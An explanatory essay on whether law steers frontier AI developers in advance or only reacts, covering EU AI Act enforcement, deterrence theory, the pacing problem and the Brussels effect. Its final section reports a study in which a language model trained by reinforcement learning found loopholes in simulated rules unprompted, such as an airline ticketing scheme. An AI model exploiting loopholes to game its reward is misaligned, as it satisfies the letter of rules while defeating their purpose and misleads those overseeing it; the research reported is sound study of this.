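# Does Law Constrain AI Development or Only React to It? The Competing Views and How to Test Them

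## What the question means: law, markets and technology as forces on AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, hold a conversation or work through a proof. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Training such a model takes enormous quantities of text and other data and many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. Governments have meanwhile written a good deal of law about AI. The European Union's data-protection regulation, in effect from May 2018, included a right to information about automated decisions, which *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) calls perhaps the first regulation of AI. The EU proposed a full AI statute in 2021 and revised it in haste after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By mid-2025, legislators in US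 states had introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI.

People disagree about how these laws affect developers. Some hold that technology and markets set the course of AI and law follows, others that law changes developers' choices in advance, and still others that law and industry shape each other. The history of the EU statute hints at why the dispute is hard to settle. The release of a chatbot changed the statute, which then applied to later models.

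### Structural and reactive law

The law at issue is positive law, meaning law made by people with the authority to make it, in statutes, regulations and court rulings. COHUBICOL's *Positive Law*, a reference entry by a research project on law and computing, includes judge-made and unwritten rules as well as legislation. It distinguishes these from morality partly because the state can in principle enforce them. A company's own safety policy is therefore not positive law, but voluntary commitments can still carry legal weight. AI developers in the EU may sign a voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, accepts adherence to the code as a way to show compliance with the statute.

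Positive law can act on AI developers as a structural constraint or as a reaction to events. A structural constraint is a lasting limit that applies to all developers within its reach and changes which options are possible or worth taking before they choose. For example, if a government forbids chipmakers to ship their best processors to a certain country without a licence, developers there have to plan around the missing chips from the start. Reactive law changes conduct only after a product, a harm or a scandal has appeared, as when parents sue a chatbot company over a child's suicide and the company alters the chatbot in response.

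Most law lies somewhere between these extremes, because every part of the definition is a matter of degree. The same lawsuit is reactive for the defendant, but a rival can read the judgment and change its own chatbot before launch. If other courts follow the ruling for years, it starts to look structural. A licence rule can become more reactive if officials rewrite it every few months or grant exemptions company by company, because developers cannot plan around it and will treat each change as another event to respond to. Whether a law is structural or reactive therefore depends on which developer it affects and when.

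People also confuse three separate questions: whether law changes conduct, when it does so, and whether the change is good. Whether law changes conduct depends on what the developer would have done without it. A duty to report serious incidents changes nothing at a company that would have reported them anyway. The question of timing arises only if the law changes something. Whether the change is good is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* quotes a similar distinction that the English jurist John Austin made in 1832: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." Austin was writing about what counts as law, but a law's effects can be separated from its merit in the same way. An executive who complains that European rules are strangling AI research is making a factual claim that the rules constrain developers. A campaigner who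 calls the same rules toothless is denying that claim. They probably also disagree about what the law ought to do, and no record of companies' conduct will settle that disagreement.

### Lessig's four forces

Law is only one of the forces that limit a developer. In *Code v2* (2006), the American law professor Lawrence Lessig describes four forces that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Architecture means the way the world is built, by nature or by people, including walls, distances, and the hardware and software of a computer network. All four affect smoking. The law forbids shops to sell cigarettes to minors, passengers expect a smoker to ask before lighting up in a car, a packet costs money, and a strong-smelling cigarette can be used in fewer places than a smokeless one. Law works by threatening punishment, norms by stigma, markets by price and architecture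 by physical burden. Lessig's earlier essay *The Constitution of Code* (1997) listed only three forces and mentioned the market in a footnote.

For a frontier developer, the market means investors, customers and the price of computing. Norms include what the developer's researchers will tolerate. Architecture is what the technology permits, including how fast the chips run, how much power a site can draw and which training methods work.

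Lessig adds that these constraints take effect at different times. His example is an air-conditioned house whose owner is away for the weekend. A lock stops an intruder at the door, and a shop that sells air conditioners requires payment before handing one over. The penalty for trespass and the neighbours' disapproval come only after the break-in. Architecture and the market therefore constrain people before they act, while law and norms impose consequences afterwards. If this account were complete, law would be reactive by nature and the dispute would be largely settled.

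Law can also constrain people before they act, partly because they can feel the threat of a later penalty. In Lessig's example, most people do not weigh the risk of jail every year before deciding not to cheat on their taxes, because they have absorbed the rule. This works only on someone who knows the law and takes it seriously, whereas a lock stops a thief who has never noticed it.

Law can also act through the other three forces, which is more important for AI. A government that wants drivers to wear seatbelts may require it directly. It may also pay for campaigns that make going without a belt shameful, subsidise insurers who give belted drivers a discount, or require carmakers to fit a lock that prevents the car from starting until the belt is fastened. The lock leaves the driver no choice about obeying, even though a legislature put it there. The US Congress did something of this kind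 with the Digital Telephony Act of 1994. As Lessig recounts, it required telephone companies to choose network designs that the police could tap. A chip export licence is a mixed case, because a developer cannot use chips it does not have, but someone still has to police the border.

A 2023 proposal by Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly shows how far indirect regulation of AI could go. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with a national registry before deploying them in the country. They would disclose, in confidence, how much computing and data went into each model, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Customers would do much of the policing, because a business that bought access to a model without checking its registration would face a penalty. Software might also repeat the check every time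 someone used the model, in which case suspending the registration would cut off access.

*Regulation by Software* (2005), a law-review note responding to Lessig, argues that software is a separate force, not a kind of architecture. Software is as hard to ignore as a wall, but it can be opaque to the people it governs and can fail suddenly. For example, a faulty registry check might cut off every customer at once or let everyone through.

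In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) also warned against treating current technology as fixed. He criticised the US Supreme Court for ruling on online indecency as if the internet had to be designed as it was then, with users' ages hidden. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI by treating the price of a chip as purely a market fact, when an export rule may have helped to set it.

### Where law can reach a developer

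A company builds and sells a frontier model in roughly seven stages, each typically associated with a kind of legal instrument.

| Stage | Instrument | How it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Securities rules | A company that sells shares to the public must register the offering and disclose its risks |
| Buying chips | Export licence | The seller may not ship without a government's permission |
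| Gathering data | Copyright | Owners of books, articles or images can sue over copying |
| Training | Safety duty | The developer must assess and reduce the model's dangers |
| Internal use | Incident report | The developer must tell an authority when something goes seriously wrong |
| Release | Approval before release | The model stays off the market until an authority agrees |
| Use by the public | Liability | People whom the product harms can claim damages |

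Internal use means running a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Safety duties often begin at a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations.

A law can change what a developer does well before the stage at which it applies. Liability arises when the public is harmed, but a developer that fears it may filter the training data years earlier. Copyright suits tend to come after the copying, but a developer that expects them may buy licences first. Changing course also becomes more expensive as development proceeds. A rule about chips can determine whether a model is ever built. By the time of release, the developer has already spent the money and has a strong reason to defend or patch the product instead of starting again.

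Requiring approval before release is the most obvious way for law to shape AI development, but such requirements are rare for general-purpose models. Hadfield finds it striking that the United States requires registration of pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings but has no registration regime specific to AI, while China registers algorithms and chatbots. The EU's rules for general-purpose models do not require developers to get approval before release. The European Commission also says that the EU's AI Act does not cover research and development before release, so it is unclear how far the Act applies to training and internal use.

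### The steps of enforcement

Officials enforce companies' legal duties, usually in steps. The EU has set out its steps in detail for what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with informal talks it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on the models. The usual first formal step is a request for information, a demand for documents or answers. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring the request or giving misleading answers,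 whatever it later concludes about the model.

In an investigation, the European Commission can demand access to a model to test it, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may cover the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) and anything else the company's employees can access. The Commission may also have the company switch off logs that would reveal what the examiners did.

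*Article 93* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, also empowers the Commission to request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. These requests are in effect orders, since under *Article 101* the Commission can fine a company for failing to carry them out.

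Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply, and hear its reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but it can reopen it if the company supplied misleading information or broke its commitments.

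Officials don't have to take these steps in order. Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings, based on an initial finding that the company broke the rules. Much of the process is also hard to see from outside. For example, a company that changes its model during a dialogue pays no fine and may leave no public record of the change.

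American enforcement uses different procedures but goes through similar stages. An agency or a state attorney general demands documents, investigates, and then either settles for a binding order or sues, in which case a judge usually decides the remedy.

In December 2026 a fair number of bodies can act against a frontier developer, though legislators created few of them for that purpose. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), while national market surveillance authorities check AI systems once they are on the market. Enforcement by the Office and national authorities began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). National data-protection authorities can act where a developer has used personal data. The United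 States has no single AI regulator. The Commerce Department grants or refuses export licences, the Securities and Exchange Commission polices what companies tell investors, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues unfair or deceptive business practices. State attorneys general enforce state law, including California's frontier-AI statute, SB 53. In China the Cyberspace Administration oversees the registration of algorithms and chatbots. Copyright owners and injured users can also sue a developer without a regulator's permission.

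## The view that technology and markets lead and law follows

The reactive view is that law follows technology and markets. Its proponents argue that the authorities that can now act against a frontier developer mostly step in after the important decisions, when the developer has already bought the chips, trained the model and found customers. They think courts and regulators have little influence over which models companies build, or how soon. One can hold this view without thinking law is useless.

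### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The best-known argument for this view comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once many people use it, the effects are plain, but businesses and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. A legislator drafting rules for language models in 2019 could hardly have known that teenagers would confide in the models or that companies would use them to write software. Both uses are known in 2026, but withdrawing a popular model would now break the products of every business that relies on it.

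Collingridge thought control was still possible, and recommended keeping technologies flexible, spreading decisions among many people and moving in steps small enough that mistakes do little damage. Frontier AI is hard to reconcile with this advice, since a few companies make enormous investments and release the results to millions of people at once. The dilemma may also apply imperfectly to AI, because developers replace their models every few months, so a rule that comes too late for one model can still apply to the next. Data centres and customers' dependence on AI are harder to undo, however.

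A related argument, known as the "pacing problem", is that law changes more slowly than technology. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has argued that legislation, agency rulemaking and court review are all falling behind new technologies. Part of the reason is procedural. Law professor Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), describes how US agencies must analyse a proposed rule's effects, take public comments and prepare for lawsuits before the rule takes effect. Many agencies avoid making rules, and the rules they do make may address practices that companies have already dropped.

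Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would still have to know what to put in the law.

### Why a race weakens the law

Another argument for the reactive view is that competition can push developers to release a model before they have met a legal duty. A developer that delays a finished model may immediately lose customers and investors to a rival, while the penalty for breaking the rule is uncertain, may come years later and is usually capped.

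Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of €20 billion. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. If the developer thinks it has a one in ten chance of paying that much, the expected cost of breaking the rule is €60 million. If it thinks a three-month delay would send 1% of its yearly sales to a rival, waiting costs €200 million. The rival can make the same calculation, so a developer that would prefer to wait cannot count on others to do the same.

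Lawmakers can reason in a similar way about other countries. If they think strict rules will slow their own companies, and doubt that a rival country will adopt the same rules, they expect to lose jobs and military advantage for very little safety, because a foreign company will build the dangerous model anyway. So they hold back from regulating, which gives the rival country's lawmakers a reason to do the same. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI was titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

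Developers worry about helping their rivals. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is evidence of competitive pressure, though it doesn't directly show how Anthropic weighs legal risk. Such secrecy also leaves lawmakers knowing less about what they are trying to regulate.

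The race argument is stronger when the penalty is a fine than when it is a ban. The calculation above omits the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that fears losing customers to a rival has even more reason to fear such an order, because it would send customers to that rival. A rule that binds every company selling in a market also removes much of the advantage of ignoring it, provided the authorities enforce it evenly. Rivalry between countries does not always delay legislation. The EU wanted to be first to set a standard that others would copy, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was partly an attempt to put the United States ahead of Europe and China in making the rules.

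### Tenfold in a year

The gap in speed is easiest to see in the EU. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. METR measures models' progress by their "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. That is about 3.3 doublings in twelve months, or roughly a tenfold increase. At that rate, a developer whose best model had a two-hour horizon when the duties began would have one with a twenty-hour horizon by the time the Commission could fine the developer.

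The result depends heavily on the period used to measure the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023, or a sevenfold rise in a year. Its estimate for the whole series of models was about 196 days, or a less than fourfold rise in a year.

Critics have also questioned what the measure means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to thirty minutes were about equally hard for AI. A tenfold rise in time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than one from thirty minutes to five hours. That matters less for this calculation, because the best models had passed half an hour before August 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed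 for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be off by a factor of more than two.

A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the trend predicted. The tenfold rise is best read as measuring progress on well-defined software tasks, and progress in messier work was probably slower.

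Even a true tenfold rise would not make every rule obsolete. A duty to assess and reduce a model's dangers applies to a twenty-hour model as much as to a two-hour one. Rules that name a particular technique or quantity become outdated more easily. For example, more efficient training methods can make a compute threshold obsolete. The duties were also legally binding throughout the year before enforcement began, and some developers may have complied during that year because they expected enforcement.

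### What prompts lawmakers to act

If law follows technology, lawmakers should become more active after a striking product appears. One analyst tested this for AI and nuclear energy from 2015 to 2025, using a worldwide database of news coverage, Google search figures and a hand-coded list of regulatory events. Regulatory events concerning AI rose from 0.15 a month before the launch of ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards. The increase came during the most favourable sustained coverage of AI in the data, which counts against the common belief that alarming news drives regulation. Once the analyst controlled for how often people searched for AI, the volume of coverage added no predictive value. Lawmakers may respond to whatever the public is paying attention to.

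The evidence is thin, however. The statistical tests could not establish whether public attention led to regulation or whether laws, coverage and new capabilities were all rising together. The monthly rates imply only about fifteen events in the eight years before ChatGPT, so coding a few of them differently could change the result. Counting events also does not show whether any of them changed what a developer did. The EU had proposed its AI statute nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, although legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models only afterwards.

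### Regretting the lag and defending it

People who agree that law lags behind technology can disagree about whether it should, and some want to close the gap. Thibault Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, checked eight EU digital statutes adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria for how well a law can adapt. About three quarters of the statutes require someone to collect data on their effects, but only one requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large online platforms. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. Scheduled reviews typically come every three to five years. The AI Act lists technological breakthroughs as a ground for revision but doesn't require the Commission to act on them.

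Schrepel wants legislators to put lasting principles in the main statute and leave technical details to instruments that officials can change quickly. He would also let national authorities and outside bodies trigger a review. These changes would help the law adapt faster, but frequent revision might make it less of a structural constraint.

Dickinson thinks the lag is mostly good and that "legal restrictions should follow innovation, not precede it." He argues that societies have greeted new technologies, from the printing press to comic books and video games, with wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. He also argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered knowledge they would need to write good rules early, and that large companies have the most to gain from shaping those rules and can best afford to comply with them. When Mississippi required social-media platforms to verify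 users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

His alternative is the common law, the general rules on negligence, fraud, contracts and property damage that judges develop case by case. Most of these rules are standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care. A legislator who writes a detailed rule has to decide in advance what it will require, whereas a standard leaves that decision to a judge who knows the facts. A posted speed limit is easier to follow than a ban on driving unreasonably fast, but someone has to revise the limit when cars or roads change.

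Dickinson's main cautionary example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers and extended in 1996 to practically every machine connected to the internet. The Act forbade people to exceed their "authorized access", so once every office had computers, an employee who checked private email at work had arguably broken federal law. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons. The example also counts against Dickinson's remedy, because he generally recommends broad wording, and broad wording caused the trouble here. Courts took 25 years after the 1996 extension to settle what the words meant.

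Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make a shorter case for waiting in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, published on the legal website Lawfare. They call statutes "sticky" because companies reorganise around them and people whose work depends on compliance then defend them. If legislators must act, they say, the statute should include a sunset clause, under which it expires unless renewed, and a sunrise clause, which delays it until officials can enforce it. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians have the patience for this and would rather rely on courts. If a chatbot defames someone, for example, a court can ask whether the company was at fault for publishing a damaging falsehood, as it would with a newspaper. Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts can be slow, but prefer that to a mistaken statute that is hard to undo.

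Their argument is weakest for harms that money cannot repair. A lawsuit can compensate someone whom a chatbot has defamed, but no damages award could make up for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people or causes losses greater than the developer's assets. Dickinson and Frazier would allow narrow, temporary statutes where new systemic risks emerge. That exception could be large, because legislators cite such risks as their main reason for regulating frontier developers in particular.

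The case for waiting also fits poorly with the reactive view as a description of how law works, because an early statute can threaten innovation only if it influences technology. Dickinson and Frazier warn that early statutes divert investment and can have effects far beyond the place that passed them. They cite a California rule on furniture flammability that in effect became a national standard and filled American homes with potentially toxic flame retardants. If that is right, law can change what companies make on a large scale.

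### Jasanoff's objection

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, rejects the idea that law lags behind technology. The University of Oxford's summary of her 2025 Clarendon lectures describes the usual account as one in which "facts and artifacts come first and norms afterwards". That account treats technology as if it developed outside the law. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026), she disputes the assumption that science and technology are higher authorities that the law must follow.

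Jasanoff, in *Law, Science, and Technology*, argues that law shapes what people accept as proof, who owns an invention and which risks are tolerable, and so helps set the conditions for discovery. Jasanoff (2007), in *Making Order*, even suggests that studying a patent case may reveal as much about how scientific knowledge is made as studying a laboratory. An AI developer relies on law from its first day. It exists as a company because the law lets investors pool money without risking everything they own. Contracts secure its chips, and trade-secret law helps it keep its methods from rivals. Company, contract and trade-secret law thus help create the market that the reactive view treats as a separate force.

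Jasanoff's objection refutes the claim that AI grew up in a legal vacuum. It is weaker against the claim that law fails to limit developers, because much of this background law helps them. Company law and trade secret law may even speed up the race. Supporters of the reactive view can accept all of Jasanoff's history and still say that legal limits on frontier AI arrive late.

A simpler reply to the claim that law lags behind technology is that existing general laws apply to a new product from the day it appears. Fraud law, for example, covers fraud committed with a chatbot. Dickinson uses this point to argue that new statutes are rarely necessary, but it also means that counting the months until the first AI statute exaggerates the delay. Italy's data-protection authority used the EU's data-protection regulation to block ChatGPT about 120 days after its launch, years before the AI Act's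 rules for such models took effect. Even so, the regulation had been in force for more than four years when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the authority acted only after the public had been using the chatbot for months.

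## The view that law steers developers in advance

Supporters of the steering view hold that law mostly changes developers' choices in advance, without any penalty. They think cases like the Italian regulator's order against ChatGPT give a misleading picture. Enforcement records consist largely of conduct that the law failed to prevent, and a duty that worked perfectly would produce no cases. If a company's lawyers warn against copying a library of pirated books and the engineers drop the plan, nobody sues and no court rules, so the change leaves no public trace.

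This is a good reason not to judge a law by counting its fines, but it doesn't show that the law works. A rule that everyone ignores and nobody enforces would also leave an empty court record, as would a rule that requires what companies already do. Supporters of the steering view therefore need to explain why a developer would change its plans before anyone has caught it doing something wrong.

### Rules that apply during development

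Law can steer developers in advance partly because many AI laws impose duties while a company is still building or selling its product. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Margot Kaminski (2023) calls this approach risk regulation. It accepts some risk in exchange for a technology's benefits and tries to measure and reduce that risk, usually under the supervision of an expert agency. It tries to "channel technological development and uses as they occur", rather than ban the activity or use liability to compensate people after an injury.

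Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks this approach suits AI in many ways because AI's harms resemble those of pollution. If a hiring program rejects slightly too many qualified applicants from one group, no single applicant may be able to prove that they would otherwise have been hired. Other harms haven't happened yet, so there is nobody to compensate. A duty to check the program before selling it applies even when nobody can prove they were harmed.

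She is also critical of risk regulation. It usually requires developers to examine their data, assess the system's likely impact, reduce the harms they find and "maybe disclose some things to someone". When she wrote, two of her three main examples were voluntary frameworks and the third, the EU's AI Act, was still a draft. She argues that legislators who choose risk regulation have already decided that the technology will go ahead and needs only adjustment. Risk regulation is therefore better at influencing how developers build a model than whether they build it, and supporters of the reactive view could fairly call that a concession to the technology.

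Hadfield argues that governments first need legal infrastructure, meaning the institutions and procedures for making and implementing rules. She, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry mainly because officials cannot regulate models they don't know about. They suggested requiring registration for models just larger than OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest available, because that size marked the limit of what officials knew. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that point. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that its rivals had not tested for, the government could suspend registrations, which would give the rivals a reason to run the test themselves before release.

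Hadfield argues for licensing private regulators rather than AI models. Under a plan she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the government would set the required outcome. It might require, for example, that a model make it no easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private firms would compete to design the tests and safeguards, and every developer would have to hire one of these firms and meet its requirements.

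Developers might hire the most lenient firm, but Hadfield argues that a firm that missed the government's target would lose its licence, and with it all its customers. That works only if the government can measure the outcome, which is difficult for rare catastrophes. If ten years passed without a biological attack, the government still could not tell whether the regulator had been careful or lucky. Both of Hadfield's plans are proposals, so they describe how law could steer developers but are not evidence that it does.

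### When a penalty deters

A developer may also comply because it fears a penalty. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1974) treats breaking the law as a choice people make when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else.

Let G be the gain from an offence, F the penalty and p the probability of having to pay it. An offender who escapes keeps G, and one who is caught keeps G − F. The expected gain is therefore:

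(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − p × F

The offence is unprofitable on average when p × F is greater than G. This version assumes that the offender is indifferent to risk.

As an invented example, suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and would gain $500 million by skipping a safety step. A fine of 3% of revenue, the AI Act's maximum rate for such a company, would be $1.5 billion. That fine deters the developer only if the chance of paying it exceeds one third. If the developer thinks the chance is one in four, the expected fine is $375 million, and skipping the step still gains $125 million on average. To deter the developer at those odds, legislators would have to raise the fine above 4% of revenue.

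A penalty capped at $1 million per violation, as in California's SB 53, could not deter this developer by itself. Even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum penalty for one violation, it would come out $499 million ahead by skipping the step. It would lose money only if the authorities proved more than 500 separate violations.

Judges often say that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In the simple formula, doubling either one doubles the expected penalty. Becker shows that certainty matters more than severity to people who like taking risks, while the reverse is true of people who avoid them. A company that has staked billions on an unproven technology may be more like the risk-takers, in which case frequent inspections would deter it more than a higher maximum fine.

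Inspections cost money, however, and governments are often tempted to catch few offenders and punish them harshly. Becker notes that English-speaking countries tended to do this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Regulators could have the same difficulty with AI. They might hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on, and a developer that expected this would take the threat less seriously.

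### Costs beyond the fine

A developer could lose sales as well as pay a fine. Suppose the developer in the example earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe, and that officials would both fine it and take its model off the European market for two months. It would lose about $2.1 billion in sales. If it counts all of those sales as a loss, the chance of punishment needed to deter it falls from one third to about 14%.

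Personal liability gives managers more reason to obey the law, because a manager who approved skipping the step would get little of the $500 million and might lose their career, while the company would keep most of the money. Business customers may also drop a supplier that is under investigation, long before the regulator reaches a decision, and a damaged reputation can make it harder to recruit researchers or raise money. Some developers will obey a rule even when breaking it would be profitable. Becker's full model allows for such influences, including a person's general willingness to break the law.

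Legal uncertainty can make companies even more cautious. Courts have yet to interpret most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company lawyer may read these duties too broadly because the resulting delay may go unnoticed, while reading them too narrowly could mean taking the blame for a large fine. A vague new statute can therefore constrain companies more than it would once courts had interpreted it. Vagueness can also weaken the constraint, because an ambitious company may read every ambiguity in its own favour.

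These extra deterrents make Becker's theory more realistic but harder to disprove. If a developer complies although the fine is trivial, a supporter of the steering view can always attribute this to concern for its reputation or to its lawyers. That explanation is more convincing when someone has named the relevant deterrent beforehand, or when the company's own documents mention it.

### The Brussels effect

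A law can also influence developers far outside the jurisdiction that passed it. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) described how EU rules spread around the world without treaties or other governments' cooperation. In the "de facto" form of this effect, companies adopt EU standards everywhere because following several sets of rules would cost more. In the "de jure" form, other governments copy the EU's laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them.

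In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) listed five conditions for the Brussels effect. The jurisdiction must have a large consumer market, institutions capable of regulating it, and the political will to make strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than investors' money. Finally, companies must find it impractical or unprofitable to make different versions for different markets, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

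Frontier AI models meet the conditions about market size and mobility. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, judged the EU's AI market large enough that international companies would rather comply than leave. Moving a laboratory abroad doesn't exempt a developer from rules that apply to anyone selling in the EU, and a developer that stopped selling there would lose the revenue.

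The EU's capacity to regulate these models is less certain. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) argues that the success of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models will depend on whether officials have the resources and political backing to enforce it. That backing may be weakening. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, describes an amendment to the AI Act that reduces providers' liability. PISM says the EU adopted the amendment under pressure from the United States and American technology companies.

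EU law is still strict compared with the law in most other places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Of these twenty, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Whether AI models meet the condition of non-divisibility depends on what a rule requires. Siegmann and Anderljung say a company faces high costs from "early forking", which means changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two versions. A rule that made developers remove certain biology papers from the training data would have this effect, because a second version with the papers left in would need its own training run. By contrast, a developer can easily add a label, a document or an output filter for European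 users alone.

Researchers disagree about whether the EU's rules will change what developers do outside Europe. As Schwab and colleagues report, Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code will find it cheaper to follow them worldwide. Each is probably right about some duties. Even a safety test done only for Europe may affect what a developer does elsewhere, because the developer will know about any dangerous capability the test reveals.

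So far there is more evidence that companies mention the AI Act than that they have changed their models because of it. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers' privacy policies still used the terminology of the EU's data-protection regulation, and that only the French company Mistral referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, suggests wider influence, citing a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies in which nearly half of those that mentioned the Act were headquartered outside the EU. These findings are compatible, since a privacy policy is an unlikely place to discuss the AI Act and most large companies use AI without training frontier models.

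Other governments have been slow to copy the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the American think tank CEPA, named Peru as the main imitator and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Ben Crum (2025) concludes that "experimentalist governance" better describes the Act's influence abroad. Under that approach, authorities set broad goals, let others try different ways of meeting them, and revise the rules based on the results. The Act could still influence developers this way, but companies and foreign regulators would have more say in the outcome than Bradford's theory suggests.

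### What happens when nobody enforces the rule

Critics of the steering view argue that a rule soon stops deterring if nobody enforces it. Each year without enforcement gives developers a reason to lower their estimate of p, the probability of punishment in Becker's model. If the developer in the invented example first put the chance of a $1.5 billion fine at one half, the expected fine was $750 million and complying made sense. Once it lowers the estimate to one in ten, the expected fine falls to $150 million and skipping the step becomes cheaper than complying.

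Supporters reply that enforcement often starts slowly. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* notes that critics also called the EU's data-protection regulation slow and ineffective, but fines under it had totaled €6 billion by 2026. A developer that remembers this might keep its estimate of p high through several years of little enforcement, especially if officials can punish old violations later.

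The comparison supports the steering view less than it first appears to. The fines show that regulators eventually act, but each was imposed on a company that the regulation had failed to deter. The privacy-policy study offers better support, citing earlier research that links the regulation to measurable changes in what companies worldwide disclose about their use of data. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the AI Act's general-purpose rules steer developers. If several more years pass without a penalty or a forced change, the critics' argument will be much harder to answer.

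### Loopholes

Enforcement does little good if a company can satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. AI may make this easier. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether language models would find legal loopholes without being told to look for them. They simulated 32 real sets of rules, on matters such as share trading by company insiders, drug patents and airline tickets, and left out amendments that had closed known loopholes.

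The main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was given the rules and how plans would be scored, and wrote plans to earn a high score. A second model worked out what each plan would achieve. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of what earns a reward. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system patched the rules and the main model tried again.

On average, the model's plans matched 61.25% of the historical amendments, meaning it had found the loopholes those amendments closed. In the airline simulation, one plan matched nine out of ten. It included buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city, getting off at the connection, and carrying only hand luggage so that no suitcase would go on to the final destination.

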